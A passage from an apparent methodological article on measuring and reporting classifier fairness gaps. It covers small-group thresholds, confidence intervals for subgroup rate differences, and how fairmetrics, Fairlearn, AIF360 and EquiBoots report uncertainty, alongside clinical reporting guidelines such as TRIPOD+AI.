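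### Very small groups

Many researchers leave out groups below a minimum size. Choi and colleagues note that some studies of bias in education use a cutoff of ten people. That is too low for comparing groups. In one of their simulations, a classifier ranked people equally well in a group of ten and in everyone else, with an AUROC of 0.6 and 10% positives in both, but the middle 90% of measured AUROC gaps ran from −0.56 to 0.40.

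Leaving such groups out prevents false alarms and keeps one noisy rate from determining the largest gap in a study. But if every study does this, nobody examines how classifiers treat the people in those groups. Merging them into a larger category such as "non-White" includes them in the totals but can hide a disparity. Multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population makes a small group count for little, however badly the classifier treats it.

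A better compromise is to report the small group's counts and interval without a verdict. Suppose that 40 people in Group B belong to a smaller racial group, and the classifier finds two of its seven high users. The entry could be:

> 40 people, 7 high users, 2 found. TPR 0.29 (95% Wilson interval 0.08 to 0.64). Too few high users for a comparison.

Researchers should set the minimum count for comparing groups in advance and apply it to the rate's denominator, which here is the seven high users rather than all 40 people in the group. They can leave a group below the minimum out of any "largest gap" and still publish its counts. Later studies with different people can then add to those counts until a comparison becomes possible.

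Choi and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when researchers cannot collect more data, partly because collecting more data about marginalized people can expose them to surveillance. The bootstrap can quantify the uncertainty in a small sample, but it adds no information about people outside the sample.

### What current software reports

| | fairmetrics | Fairlearn | AI Fairness 360 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
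| Rates for each group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counts for each group | Not in its sample output | Yes, on request | Yes, but weighted |
| Signed difference | Yes | No | Yes, for most measures |
| Interval for the difference | Yes | Yes, for the largest absolute difference | No |
| More than two groups | No | Yes | For a few measures |

The R package fairmetrics comes closest to the standard for comparing two groups. Its sample output in Smith, Gao and colleagues (2025), for a model of intensive-care patients, gives false negative rates of 0.38 for women and 0.62 for men, a difference of −0.24 (−0.39 to −0.09) and a ratio of 0.61 (0.44 to 0.86). The output leaves out the counts, so a reader has to estimate from the interval that each rate is based on roughly 80 actual positives. The package also measures equal opportunity with false negative rates instead of true positive rates, which reverses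 the sign of the gap. In the invented example, A minus B would be −0.10 instead of 0.10.

The package reports ten measures at once, and in its sample output the intervals for six of the ten differences exclude zero. Smith and colleagues call such differences statistically significant without correcting for the number of measures. Version 1.0.8, released in April 2026, still handles only two groups (Gao, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

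Fairlearn added a bootstrap option in version 0.10.0, before Smith and colleagues wrote that existing fairness software offers no measures of uncertainty. According to the Fairlearn documentation, `difference()` returns the largest absolute difference between groups, and `difference_ci()` bootstraps that difference. For the adjusted classifier in the invented example, `difference_ci()` would give a 95% interval of about 0.003 to 0.148, while the interval for the signed gap is −0.028 to 0.146. A reader who saw only Fairlearn's interval could wrongly conclude that the gap was significant because it excludes zero. Users can avoid this by taking the group counts from Fairlearn and computing Newcombe's interval themselves.

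Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* guide suggests that about 100 resamples can give reasonable estimates. That is too few for a 95% interval, because only two or three resamples fall beyond each limit. For the signed TPR gap in the invented example, each limit would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.01, enough to change whether the interval includes zero. A few thousand resamples make this error negligible. The guide's example uses the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles, which give a 68% interval. Fairlearn also resamples individual rows, so its intervals on MEPS don't account for the grouping of people by household and area.

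The guide rightly warns that overlapping intervals do not prove equality, but it is too cautious in advising users to consider only how wide the intervals are and whether they need more data. An interval for the gap that lies entirely within a preset margin is good evidence that the groups' rates are close.

The main metrics class in AIF360 has no function for standard errors or confidence intervals. It gives signed differences for most measures, but its equalized odds difference is the larger of two absolute gaps. It also returns true positives, false positives and other counts for each group. On MEPS these counts are weighted, and an interval computed from them would be far too narrow unless users first set the weights to 1. The latest release listed on piwheels is version 0.6.1, from April 2024.

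The main evaluation functions of all three packages take one classifier at a time, so researchers must program the paired comparison themselves. Another toolkit, EquiBoots, bootstraps differences between groups and can apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Its example lists 16 measures, but the differences in recall, true positive rate and false negative rate are the same except for sign. Counting all 16 as separate tests would make the correction stricter than necessary.

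### Reporting guidelines

Medicine has the most developed guidelines for reporting prediction models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) replaced a 2015 checklist and covers models built with regression or machine learning. It recommends evaluating performance in key subgroups and reporting any methods used to address fairness. To judge a disparity between subgroups, readers also need the subgroup counts or a confidence interval for the gap.

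A review of disease detection research, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026), recommends defining subgroups in advance and reporting confidence intervals and the numbers of patients and events. It also recommends reporting the decision thresholds and how the test set was used, which would help readers judge how much selection took place.

Papers often do not fully follow this advice. *TRIAGE* (2026) finds that papers on diagnostic AI frequently omit subgroup analysis and measures of uncertainty. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer pathology reports* (2026) checked nine studies against TRIPOD+AI. Only one fully reported its approach to fairness, and six did not report one. Those studies extracted information from text instead of predicting outcomes, so they are only a rough guide to reporting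 in prediction research.
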